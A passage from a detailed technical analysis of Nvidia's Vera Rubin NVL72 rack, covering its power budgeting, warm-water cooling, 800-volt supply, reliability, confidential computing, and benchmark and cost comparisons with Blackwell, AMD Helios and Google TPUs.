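| Nvidia, July 2026 | Peak power over 50 milliseconds, about 20% | Apparently earlier smoothing |
| ServeTheHome, August 2026, reporting Nvidia's talk | Peak power while training a language model, 13% | Apparently no smoothing |

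Less burning could explain the drop in average power, although Nvidia does not give the cause. The three peak figures measure different things, and only the 13% figure is for a particular kind of job.

The capacitors can handle only short swings in power. At a site with 40,000 GPUs, they store 16 megajoules, enough to supply 100 megawatts for 0.16 seconds. Nvidia's claim in March that they remove the need for "massive battery packs" can't apply to longer disturbances. In January, Nvidia had proposed site-level batteries to handle grid disturbances.

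### How many racks fit under 100 megawatts

A cautious operator reserves enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at the same time. This rarely happens, so part of the reserve goes unused. Nvidia's system for recovering that power is MaxLPS (Maximum Land Power Shell). Every few seconds, its software compares the GPUs' power draw with their limits and moves spare allowance to the GPUs that need it. The hardware handles millisecond spikes.

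Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At the PUE of 1.1 that Nvidia assumes, a site with a 100-megawatt supply has 90.9 megawatts for this equipment. The table shows how many NVL72 racks that could power at three different power budgets per rack, assuming for simplicity that the racks receive all of it.

| Power budget | Per rack | Racks | GPUs | Gain |
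|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs at Max-P, their highest setting | 227 kW | 400 | 28,800 | |
| GPUs at Max-Q, the efficient setting | about 190 kW | 478 | 34,400 | 20% |
| MaxLPS | about 164 kW | 555 | 40,000 | 39% |

Nvidia uses the 227-kilowatt Max-P rating for planning, and the 164-kilowatt figure follows from its example of 400 GPUs per megawatt. The difference between them appears to be the source of Nvidia's claim of "up to 40%" more GPUs, which is relative to a site that reserves Max-P for every rack. By this calculation, about half of the extra racks come from running each GPU at the lower Max-Q setting, which an operator can do without MaxLPS. The rest come from budgeting less than Max-Q per rack, because the racks aren't all expected to need their full allowance at once.

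The earlier figure, "up to 30%", dates from January. In March Nvidia linked it to Max-Q and 45°C cooling water. It also said that using water at 45°C instead of 35°C makes room for up to 10% more racks. Combined with the 20% from Max-Q, that would give 32%, which may be how Nvidia arrived at "up to 30%". It did not explain the increase to 40% in July.

Because GPUs run slower at Max-Q than at Max-P, 20% more of them do only about 11% more work when arithmetic is the limit. This assumes that Max-P makes the clock 8.5% faster, as estimated earlier. The operator also has to buy the additional racks.

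In August Nvidia published a test of MaxLPS on a Vera Rubin rack running the model DeepSeek-R1. The power that had to be reserved for the rack fell from 136 to 101 kilowatts with no loss of throughput, which would allow 35% more racks. But the planning example starts from 227 kilowatts, and Nvidia doesn't explain why the test's baseline is so much lower. An operator who had reserved 227 kilowatts per rack could fit 67% more racks just by reserving 136 instead, so the gain depends heavily on how much power the operator originally reserved.

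The number of racks a site can power also depends on the workload. Racks that serve different users reach peak power at different times, so they can share a power budget. In a training job that spans the whole site, all the racks peak together, leaving no spare power to share. Nvidia therefore expects sites that start with a lot of training to install fewer racks at first. If demand exceeds the budget, the software has to lower the GPUs' power limits, which slows them down. The wiring and cooling at each rack must still handle Max-P, so the savings come from equipment further upstream.

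Nvidia's *Inference power pilot* is more cautious than the company's marketing and tells customers to treat 40% more compute "only as an experiment starting point". The power-sharing software was still a developer preview in August. For comparison, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 GPUs, although Supermicro's allowance presumably includes storage and networking.

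### Cooling with 45°C water

Liquid enters a Vera Rubin rack at 45°C, absorbs heat from metal plates on the chips and flows to a heat exchanger called a coolant distribution unit. The unit transfers the heat to the building's separate water loop. In Nvidia's design, that water reaches the unit at 41°C.

Cooling with warm water saves energy because outdoor air can cool the water. A dry cooler, essentially a large radiator with fans, works whenever the air is sufficiently colder than the water. A chiller can cool water below the air temperature, but its compressor uses much more electricity. If a dry cooler can bring water to within 8°C of the outdoor temperature, it can deliver 41°C water on any day up to 33°C. If the racks needed liquid at 35°C, the building's water would have to be about 31°C, and the dry cooler would need extra cooling on any day above 23°C.

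The benefit depends on the climate. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year. A site in Arizona may need extra cooling for much of the year and chillers in the hottest weather. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's cooling diagram at Hot Chips left out the chiller, but Nvidia wrote in a technical post the same month that chillers remain important in hot conditions and for resilience. The building also needs a separate, colder loop for air-cooled equipment.

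Vera Rubin uses 45°C water, as Blackwell racks already did, and the 10% gain in racks is relative to systems that need 35°C water. About a fifth of a Blackwell system's cooling still relied on air, according to Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, while Vera Rubin is cooled entirely by liquid and has no fans in its trays. Nvidia also says it nearly doubled the rack's cooling performance. The increase was necessary because a Rubin GPU can draw roughly twice as much power as a Blackwell one.

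For well-planned sites, Nvidia gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. At a 100-megawatt site, the lower PUE raises the power available to computing equipment from 80 to 91 megawatts, or by 14%. But Nvidia's August breakdown of a 100-megawatt site still assigns 20 megawatts to overhead, which corresponds to the Blackwell value.

Operators often run the cooling liquid colder than necessary, which loses part of the benefit. They do this as a safety margin, because thousands of GPUs can heat up at once when a job starts and ordinary controllers react only after a sensor detects a change in temperature. Some companies, including Phaidra, are developing controllers that use the GPUs' power readings to anticipate the heat, but the racks can run at 45°C without them.

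### The status of 800-volt supply

Inside an NVL72, a metal bar carries direct current to the trays at about 50 volts. Current is power divided by voltage, so a rack at Max-P needs

227,000 ÷ 50 = 4,540 amperes

Nvidia's liquid-cooled busbars can carry up to 5,000 amperes. At 800 volts, the rack would need 284 amperes. Because the heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, the same busbar would lose 1/256 as much heat as at 50 volts.

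The NVL72 does not need 800-volt direct current. *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026) explains that conventional alternating current can still supply racks of 180 to 220 kilowatts. Nvidia's later Kyber rack will need the higher voltage because it will draw around 600 kilowatts, which would require about 12,000 amperes at 50 volts.

Customers can still connect an NVL72 to an 800-volt supply. A separate power rack converts the building's alternating current to 800 volts of direct current, and a shelf inside the NVL72 reduces that to 50 volts. Bontigui and colleagues expect a full change to 800 volts to save about 5% of a site's power by removing conversion steps. Adding a power rack to an existing building removes almost none of those steps, and they estimate that it raises the cost of electrical equipment by $400,000 to $500,000 per megawatt. They expect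 Google and Meta to be the first to connect NVL72s this way, to prepare for later racks and gain what efficiency they can.

In June, the research firm TrendForce similarly described the power rack as an option for Vera Rubin, not standard equipment, and expected large-scale use in 2028, according to a Chinese news item, 财联社's *机构：英伟达800V Power Rack成Vera Rubin选用方案 预估至Rubin Ultra世代扩大采用* (2026). In August, Nvidia said in *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* that the power rack would arrive in the second half of 2026 and a larger unit that supplies whole rows in 2027. At Hot Chips that month, Nvidia listed 800 volts among the features of its rack design. ServeTheHome found this interesting because it had heard earlier in the year that 800-volt racks were late.

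### Finding faults while the rack runs

Large training jobs fail often even if each part is reliable. If a GPU and the parts it depends on fail once in five years on average, a group of 10,000 GPUs has a failure every 4.4 hours. The operator then has to restart the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. If the job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart, each failure wastes half an hour on average, which adds up to about 11% of the total time. In Nvidia's breakdown of a 100-megawatt site, failures, restarts and checkpointing take up a similar share, 10 megawatts.

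Rubin improves reliability mainly by finding faults earlier. Each GPU has a circuit that runs health checks when the GPU would otherwise be idle. ServeTheHome reports that the previous generation's checks took a whole node offline for hours, which gave operators a reason to run them rarely. Rubin can also repair faults in its on-chip memory after installation. Nvidia does not describe the method, but chips usually do this by switching to spare cells. Vera can test its cores without being removed from the system. Nvidia's management software combines these results with thousands of other readings to predict failures, so an operator can move work off a suspect part before it breaks.

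The rack can keep running while an NVLink switch tray is being replaced, because the system routes traffic around that tray. According to Nvidia, the rack keeps running even with several switch trays missing, but more slowly. With two of the nine trays out, each GPU has 78% of its NVLink bandwidth.

Removing a compute tray takes away four GPUs and two CPUs, along with everything in their memory. A training job that uses them has to stop or continue on other GPUs, usually from a checkpoint. In inference, users whose KV caches were in the tray must wait while other GPUs recompute the caches, unless a copy exists in storage. In January Nvidia described compute trays, like switch trays, as hot-swappable and claimed that technicians could replace them without interrupting active workloads. In its March article, Nvidia made the claim about replacement during operation only for switch trays.

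Nvidia's January phrase "zero planned downtime at rack scale" is therefore accurate if it means that the other 17 compute trays can stay on, but some jobs may still be disrupted. An operator can reduce the disruption by keeping spare trays. For example, running a model on 64 of the 72 GPUs leaves two trays free to take over, but 11% of the rack's GPUs are then idle.

Nvidia also claimed in January that reliability "is no longer a limiting factor for scale", but it gave no failure rates. On earlier hardware, a small fault in a transceiver slowed the 50,000-GPU job mentioned above, and better self-tests in the GPU would not have prevented it.

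### Encryption and attestation

A company that runs its model in someone else's data center has to trust the people who operate the machines. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, might copy the model's weights or read users' prompts from memory, and someone with physical access might tap a link. Confidential computing is meant to protect customers from these threats. BlueField-4's ASTRA addresses the opposite risk by protecting the operator's network from customers.

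Vera Rubin encrypts data on the links between CPUs and GPUs, among GPUs and to other devices such as network adapters. It also isolates the customer's work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operator's software can't read. Blackwell GPUs already had such protection, but Nvidia's comparison of its Grace and Vera CPUs lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. Vera supports it, so the protected area can extend across all the CPUs and GPUs in the rack.

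Encryption is of little use if the customer's data goes to a machine with altered software. Attestation lets the customer check first. It generally works like this:

1. Each chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware and other software and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware.
2. A verification service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia supplies the list, which covers CPUs, GPUs, network adapters, firmware and drivers.
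3. If everything matches, the customer releases the key that decrypts the model's weights inside the protected area.

Customers can run the check through Nvidia's online service or in a data center with no outside connection. Either way, they have to trust Nvidia, which makes the chips and decides which software is approved. The system also can't stop an operator from switching the machine off, or fix a flaw in the customer's own program that leaks data.

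Nvidia promises "near-native performance" with encryption on, but its January article gives no measurements. The Blackwell B200 test cited earlier is some reason for caution, since link encryption added about 11 microseconds to a short write between two GPUs. If Rubin had the same delay in each of the 116 expert exchanges that DeepSeek-V3 needs per token, every token would take about 1.3 milliseconds longer. A user receiving 100 tokens per second would see a slowdown of about 11%. A fixed delay would affect large transfers much less, so encryption should slow prefill less than decode.

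## What tests show about speed and cost

Published speedups for the Vera Rubin NVL72 over Nvidia's Blackwell racks range from 1.4 to 30 times. Nearly all come from Nvidia or a company that rents out Nvidia's hardware. The tests use different models and baselines, and they compare the racks at different response speeds.

### How one pair of curves gives both 2x and 10x

Larger batches raise a rack's throughput, the tokens per second it produces for all users together, but lower its interactivity, the speed at which each user receives tokens. Engineers therefore test a system at many batch sizes and plot throughput against interactivity. Dividing throughput by the power supplied gives throughput per megawatt.

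A simple model shows why the ratio between two such curves varies so much from point to point. Suppose each decode step on an old system takes a fixed 5 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds per user. With 100 users, a step takes 10 milliseconds, so each user receives 100 tokens per second and the system produces 10,000. A new system is exactly twice as fast, taking a fixed 2.5 milliseconds per step plus 0.025 milliseconds per user.

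| Tokens per second per user | Old system, total | New system, total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18,000 | 38,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 150 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5 |
| 180 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 200 | can't run | 20,000 | |

At 180 tokens per second, a step can take at most 5.6 milliseconds. The old system uses a fixed 5 milliseconds per step, which leaves about half a millisecond, enough for 11 users. The new system has 3 milliseconds left, enough for 122. It therefore serves 11 times as many users at that speed, even though no part of it is more than twice as fast. When both systems serve the same number of users, the new one is always twice as fast.

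### January: Nvidia's projections

In its January article, Nvidia projected that the Vera Rubin NVL72 would have up to ten times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72, and as little as a tenth of the cost per token. The projections were for Kimi-K2-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot with 1 trillion weights. Nvidia mentions workloads of about 8,000 output tokens, which take 160 seconds at 50 tokens per second, but the article's text doesn't give the input length or the exact speed per user for the tenfold gain.

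Rubin's cost advantage is largest, according to the article, roughly where the older racks' throughput falls steeply as users demand more speed. In the simple model, hardware that is only a few times better can produce a tenfold ratio in that region.

### July: a tenfold gain over a year-old baseline

CoreWeave published the first measurements in July. Its Vera Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72 when each user received about 150 tokens per second. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that this rate per user was about 50% faster than the "fast mode" AI companies were then selling.

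The model was DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Each request was a single turn with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. CoreWeave says it used the main software optimizations for both racks, including 4-bit numbers, separate GPUs for prefill and decode, and multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead.

Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results independently, and they point out several limits. CoreWeave used an engineering sample from Dell, a pre-production rack with no network to other racks. CoreWeave's GB200 figures dated from 2025, when the GB200 rack's software was much less mature. DeepSeek R1 was also no longer in wide use.

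The way CoreWeave counts power matters too. Its figure includes only output tokens but the power of all the GPUs, even those running prefill. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, normally divides output by the power of the decode GPUs alone. If half the GPUs run prefill, that doubles the result. Ibarra and colleagues therefore converted their own Blackwell data to CoreWeave's method before comparing:

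| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's lead over GB300, July 2026 | Rubin's lead over GB200, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 times | under 3 times at low speeds |
| 150 | between 2 and 4 times | about 10 times |
| 200 | about 4 times | about 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB200 can't run |
| 350 | GB300 can't run | GB200 can't run |

All these ratios are per megawatt. The 5.4 comes from the last point that a GB300 can reach, where it barely works. (The opening of the SemiAnalysis article gives this as a lead over GB200, but its own data show that no GB200 reaches 300 tokens per second.)

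The cost figures in the same article allow a rough estimate of how much of Rubin's advantage came from comparing it with a GB200 running old software. At 150 tokens per second, a token from the GB200 with 2025 software cost about 8 times as much as one from Rubin. With July 2026 software, it cost about 1.5 times as much at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and 3 times as much at 200, so the ratio at 150 was probably between those figures. Since the GB200 hardware had not changed, the newer software must have made it roughly 3 to 5 times as productive at 150 tokens per second (8 ÷ 3 to 8 ÷ 1.5).

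In April 2026, Nvidia reported that software changes alone had made the GB300 up to 2.7 times as fast on one DeepSeek R1 test in six months, so a performance baseline can quickly become outdated.

CoreWeave's comparison is still partly justified, because it uses early results for both the new rack and the older one, and Rubin's software will improve too. Ibarra and colleagues also think the test may understate Rubin's advantage, because DeepSeek R1 is fairly small by current standards and a single turn with 8,000 input tokens makes little use of Rubin's extra memory bandwidth and CPU memory.

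Some press coverage confused the units. The headline of *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives Rubin's output as 800,000 tokens per second from 150 megawatts. That is only about 5,300 tokens per second per megawatt, while SemiAnalysis lists 70,703 for Rubin even at 350 tokens per second per user. Almost certainly, 150 was the speed per user and 800,000 was the output of a single megawatt.

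CoreWeave also describes three customers, among them a cybersecurity company and a search engine, that expect similar gains. It gives no measurements from them.

### August: thirtyfold on long agent sessions

A month later Nvidia raised its claim to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, this time compared with the newer GB300. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports measurements on real hardware with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia ran the test itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The post's text does not give the interactivity at which the 30-fold difference occurred.

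The requests came from AgentX, SemiAnalysis's collection of recorded coding sessions. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes sessions of many turns, with contexts of up to 1 million tokens and bursts of work by sub-agents. More than 95% of the input tokens have a KV cache stored from an earlier turn.

On such a workload, the performance of two racks can differ much more than their specifications do. If a turn has 200,000 tokens of context and 95% of them are cached, the GPUs process only 10,000 tokens instead of 20 times as many. A rack that runs out of room for caches under load can therefore be much slower than one that keeps them. Each GPU has the same amount of HBM in both racks, but a Vera Rubin rack has up to 54 terabytes of CPU memory and a GB300 rack has about 17. The extra memory may explain part of the gain, although Nvidia published no breakdown.

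The test did not measure how fast the Vera CPU runs tools. By November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) counted Rubin among the systems on InferenceX. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) mentions a lead on AgentX that month but does not repeat the figure of 30.

### MLPerf results since September

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities. It fixes the model, the data and the accuracy that a system must reach, so testers have somewhat less freedom to choose the conditions than in the earlier comparisons. Nvidia first entered the Vera Rubin NVL72 in September, as a preview submission to MLPerf Inference v6.1.

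Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the totals. Dividing them by the number of GPUs gives Rubin's lead over GB300:

| Model | No time limit | Moderate limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, which also reads images | 1.8 times | 1.9 times | 3.7 times |

For DeepSeek R1, the moderate limit requires about 12 tokens per second per user, and the strict limit requires about 67. For Qwen3-VL, the limits are 12 seconds and 1.5 seconds per request. The lead grows as the limits tighten, as in the simple model. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* uses 3.7 as its headline figure.

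In November Nvidia published much larger gains on a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which uses coding and office tasks for agents. In the coding sessions and workflows that Nvidia (2026) plotted, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Running Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 model at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, Vera Rubin had over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of GB300. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result.

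A footnote gives the underlying figures:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Wait for the first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

The ratio is 11 per kilowatt and 28 per GPU. The GB300 served only one request per GPU, compared with 32 for Rubin, so it was probably near its maximum speed per user. Fifty tokens per second is harder to reach than it sounds because the benchmark measures speed end to end. If that includes the wait for the first token, a 300-token answer has to finish within 6 seconds, so a 2-second wait leaves only 4 seconds to generate it.

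The two systems also did not give users quite the same service, since one in ten Rubin requests waited at least 4.7 seconds for its first token. The power figures look inconsistent too. Rubin's comes to 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, which matches a full rack at its 227-kilowatt maximum, while GB300's comes to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, less than the GPU alone can draw. A higher figure for GB300 would increase Rubin's lead per kilowatt.

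Training gains are much smaller. In MLPerf Training v6.1, also from November, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required accuracy in 4.14 minutes, according to Nvidia (2026). The same number of GB300 GPUs took 8.03 minutes, so Rubin was 1.94 times as fast. Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests, which covered two smaller language models, an image generator, a recommendation system, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nvidia says newer software has since shortened some of these runs, but MLCommons has not verified the reruns.

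### From throughput to cost per token

Ibarra and colleagues estimate what each GPU costs its owner per hour, including its share of the rack, the building and the electricity. Their July figures are $3.57 for Vera Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. Dividing by the tokens produced in an hour gives the cost per token. In the DeepSeek R1 test without a time limit, each Rubin GPU produced 16,435 tokens per second:

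$3.57 ÷ (16,435 × 3,600) = $0.060 per million tokens

The same calculation for the other results, with Kimi K3's taken from MLPerf Endpoints, gives:

| Test | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Saving with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no time limit | $0.060 | $0.070 | 1.2 times |
| DeepSeek R1, moderate limit | $0.061 | $0.093 | 1.5 times |
| DeepSeek R1, strict limit | $0.109 | $0.181 | 1.7 times |
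| Kimi K3 agents, 50 tokens per second | $0.77 | $14 | 19 times |

An operator who processes documents overnight would therefore save about 14% by using Rubin, while one who runs fast agents on a very large model might save about 95%. Nvidia promised in January that Rubin would cut costs to a tenth of GB200's. On DeepSeek R1 with the strict limit, GB200 comes to $0.153, and Rubin costs about 30% less.

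A Rubin GPU costs 1.5 times as much per hour as a GB300, so a model that trains only 1.4 times as fast on Rubin costs slightly more to train. The training still finishes sooner, and the owner may prefer Rubin if electricity or floor space is scarce.

Very fast answers remain expensive on any GPU. In CoreWeave's test, Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's cost at $4.18 per million output tokens when each user receives 350 tokens per second. At that speed, each GPU produces about 237 tokens per second, less than one user receives.

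These rates also cast some doubt on Nvidia's August cost claim. Nvidia said Rubin had up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt and that its tokens cost up to 35 times less. In SemiAnalysis's figures, the gain per dollar is smaller than the gain per megawatt. At 300 tokens per second, Rubin leads GB300 by 5.4 times per megawatt and 5 times per dollar. At that ratio, a gain of 30 times per megawatt would mean about 28 times per dollar. Nvidia may have assumed different costs, or taken the two maximums from different points on the curve.

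### AMD Helios and Google's TPUs

AMD's Helios is the most direct rival. It also has 72 GPUs, of a type called the MI455X, and Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, explain that any two of them can communicate in a single hop. The figures for Helios below come from Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*:

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
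| HBM4 capacity | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 1,700 TB/s | 1,382 TB/s |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2,900 petaflops | 2,520 dense, 3,600 sparse |

According to the headline of *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026), AMD leads in arithmetic only per GPU. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so a lead per GPU must also be a lead per rack. The headline probably compares AMD's rate with Nvidia's dense rate for one GPU but with Nvidia's sparse rate for the rack.

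AMD claims 21,333 tokens per second per GPU in MLPerf's DeepSeek R1 test without a time limit, up to 30% more than Rubin. Nvidia's published total gives the same ratio. But the only source for AMD's claim, Hart, is not very reliable, since the article still lists Vera Rubin as expected in late 2026 or 2027. Rubin's lead over GB300 is also smallest without a time limit, and a test in that mode gives little idea of how AMD's Helios would handle agents that need fast answers.

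AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar than competing racks. Reported prices suggest a larger gap. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, while Bernstein values an NVL72 at $9.1 million. A rack that is 30% faster and costs about 40% less would produce more than twice as many tokens per dollar of purchase price. AMD would be unlikely to claim only 30% if that were true, so the two prices probably cover different equipment or come from different dates.

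HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 older AMD MI355X GPUs had the highest DeepSeek R1 totals in September, but the cluster had seven times as many GPUs as the Vera Rubin entry.

The available comparisons for Google's chips are with Blackwell. Shan and colleagues tested the TPUv7 on AgentX in November and found that it matched or beat GB300 per dollar on some models. On Qwen3.5, it beat GB300 at every interactivity level when both used 8-bit numbers, and was about equal when GB300 used less accurate 4-bit numbers. On Kimi K3, it was competitive with GB300.

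This result and Rubin's large lead over GB300 on Kimi K3 can't be combined to show that Rubin is many times cheaper than a TPU. The tests use different requests and software, and the GB300 result could be much stronger in one than in the other. A baseline's speed also depends partly on how much effort its owner has put into it. Shan and colleagues report that after Google's first Qwen3.5 result, Nvidia had engineers and AI agents work nights and weekends on a better GB300 entry.

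### How much of the gain comes from codesign

Nvidia says Vera Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens within a month, using a quarter as many GPUs as Grace Blackwell. It credits codesign for the reduction. But a Rubin GPU does dense 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the GPU in a GB200. If both systems use their arithmetic units equally well, that alone reduces the number of GPUs to 29% of what Grace Blackwell needs. Getting to 25% takes a further gain of only 14% in training speed per GPU.

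In tests, Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.94 times as fast as GB300, and in an earlier MLPerf round GB300 was up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200. Multiplying the two makes Rubin at most 3.1 times as fast as GB200, still short of a factor of four. However, DeepSeek-V3 is much smaller than the model in Nvidia's example, and a larger model might gain more from the faster links.

For inference, the obvious comparison is between Rubin's twofold lead at low interactivity and its memory bandwidth, which Ibarra and colleagues put at 2.8 times that of GB300. This makes Rubin look disappointing, but the first figure is per megawatt and the second is per GPU. SemiAnalysis's ratios imply that a Rubin GPU uses about 1.4 times as much power as a GB300 GPU, counting its share of the rack and building:

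5 × (3.57 ÷ 2.36) ÷ 5.4 = 1.4

A twofold lead per megawatt therefore corresponds to a lead of about 2.8 times per GPU. Nvidia has since lowered the bandwidth specification to 2.4 times that of GB300.

The next table compares measured gains per GPU over GB300 with the improvement in the component most likely to limit speed. The choice of component is a judgment, and the training rows assume 4-bit arithmetic.

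| Test | Measured gain | Component gain | Measured ÷ component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 | 2.3, arithmetic | 0.8 |
| Training, six other tests | 1.4 to 1.6 | 2.3, arithmetic | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| DeepSeek R1, no time limit | 1.7 | 2.3, arithmetic | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, strict limit | 2.5 | 2.4, bandwidth | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 at CoreWeave, up to 100 tokens per second | about 2.8 | 2.4, bandwidth | 1.2 |
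| Qwen3-VL, strict limit | 3.7 | 2.4, bandwidth | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 agents | 28 | 2.4, bandwidth | 12 |

In the first five rows, faster components account for all or nearly all of the gain, and codesign adds an estimated 0 to 20% on top of that. Faster components explain much less of the gain in the last two rows. Codesign may well contribute there, through faster exchanges between GPUs or more room for caches. But GB300 is near its limit in those two tests, and near that limit even a system that is uniformly twice as fast can appear 11 times as fast.

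The other chips can still contribute when the ratio is low, because slower links would have wasted some of the GPU's speed if Nvidia had sped up only the GPU. In the earlier estimate for DeepSeek-V3's expert exchanges, with 128 tokens per GPU, doubling NVLink's bandwidth saves about 13 microseconds in each of 58 layers, or 0.75 milliseconds per token. For a user who receives 100 tokens per second, that is about 7% of the time. The saving comes from matching the links' speed to the GPU's, though, and any equally fast link would provide it.

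No published test appears to separate these effects. Testers could do so by keeping the model, software, requests and power limit the same, changing one part of the rack at a time, and publishing the whole curve for each version. The rack keeps running without some of its NVLink switch trays, so an operator could already remove four of the nine and measure performance with 56% of the bandwidth. Oracle plans to offer Rubin GPUs with Xeon hosts. Comparing these systems with an NVL72 could show the value of the coherent link to Vera, if both had the same memory and NVLink connections.

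The test would also have to change parts in combination, since the case for codesign is that they help each other. Suppose a rack with slow GPUs and slow links produces 100 units of work. Faster GPUs alone raise this to 160, faster links alone to 110, and both together to 220. Independent gains would give only

100 × 1.6 × 1.1 = 176

so the combination adds another 25%. Blackwell GPUs can't use NVLink 6, but an operator could imitate the slower versions by lowering Rubin's clock and memory speeds and removing switch trays.

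Even that 25% could come from good balance rather than from the features Nvidia built into both ends of the links, such as counted writes. Testing this takes one more version, with links that are just as fast but lack those features. If this version also reaches 220, the features add nothing to speed, but if it reaches only 200, they account for the last 10%.
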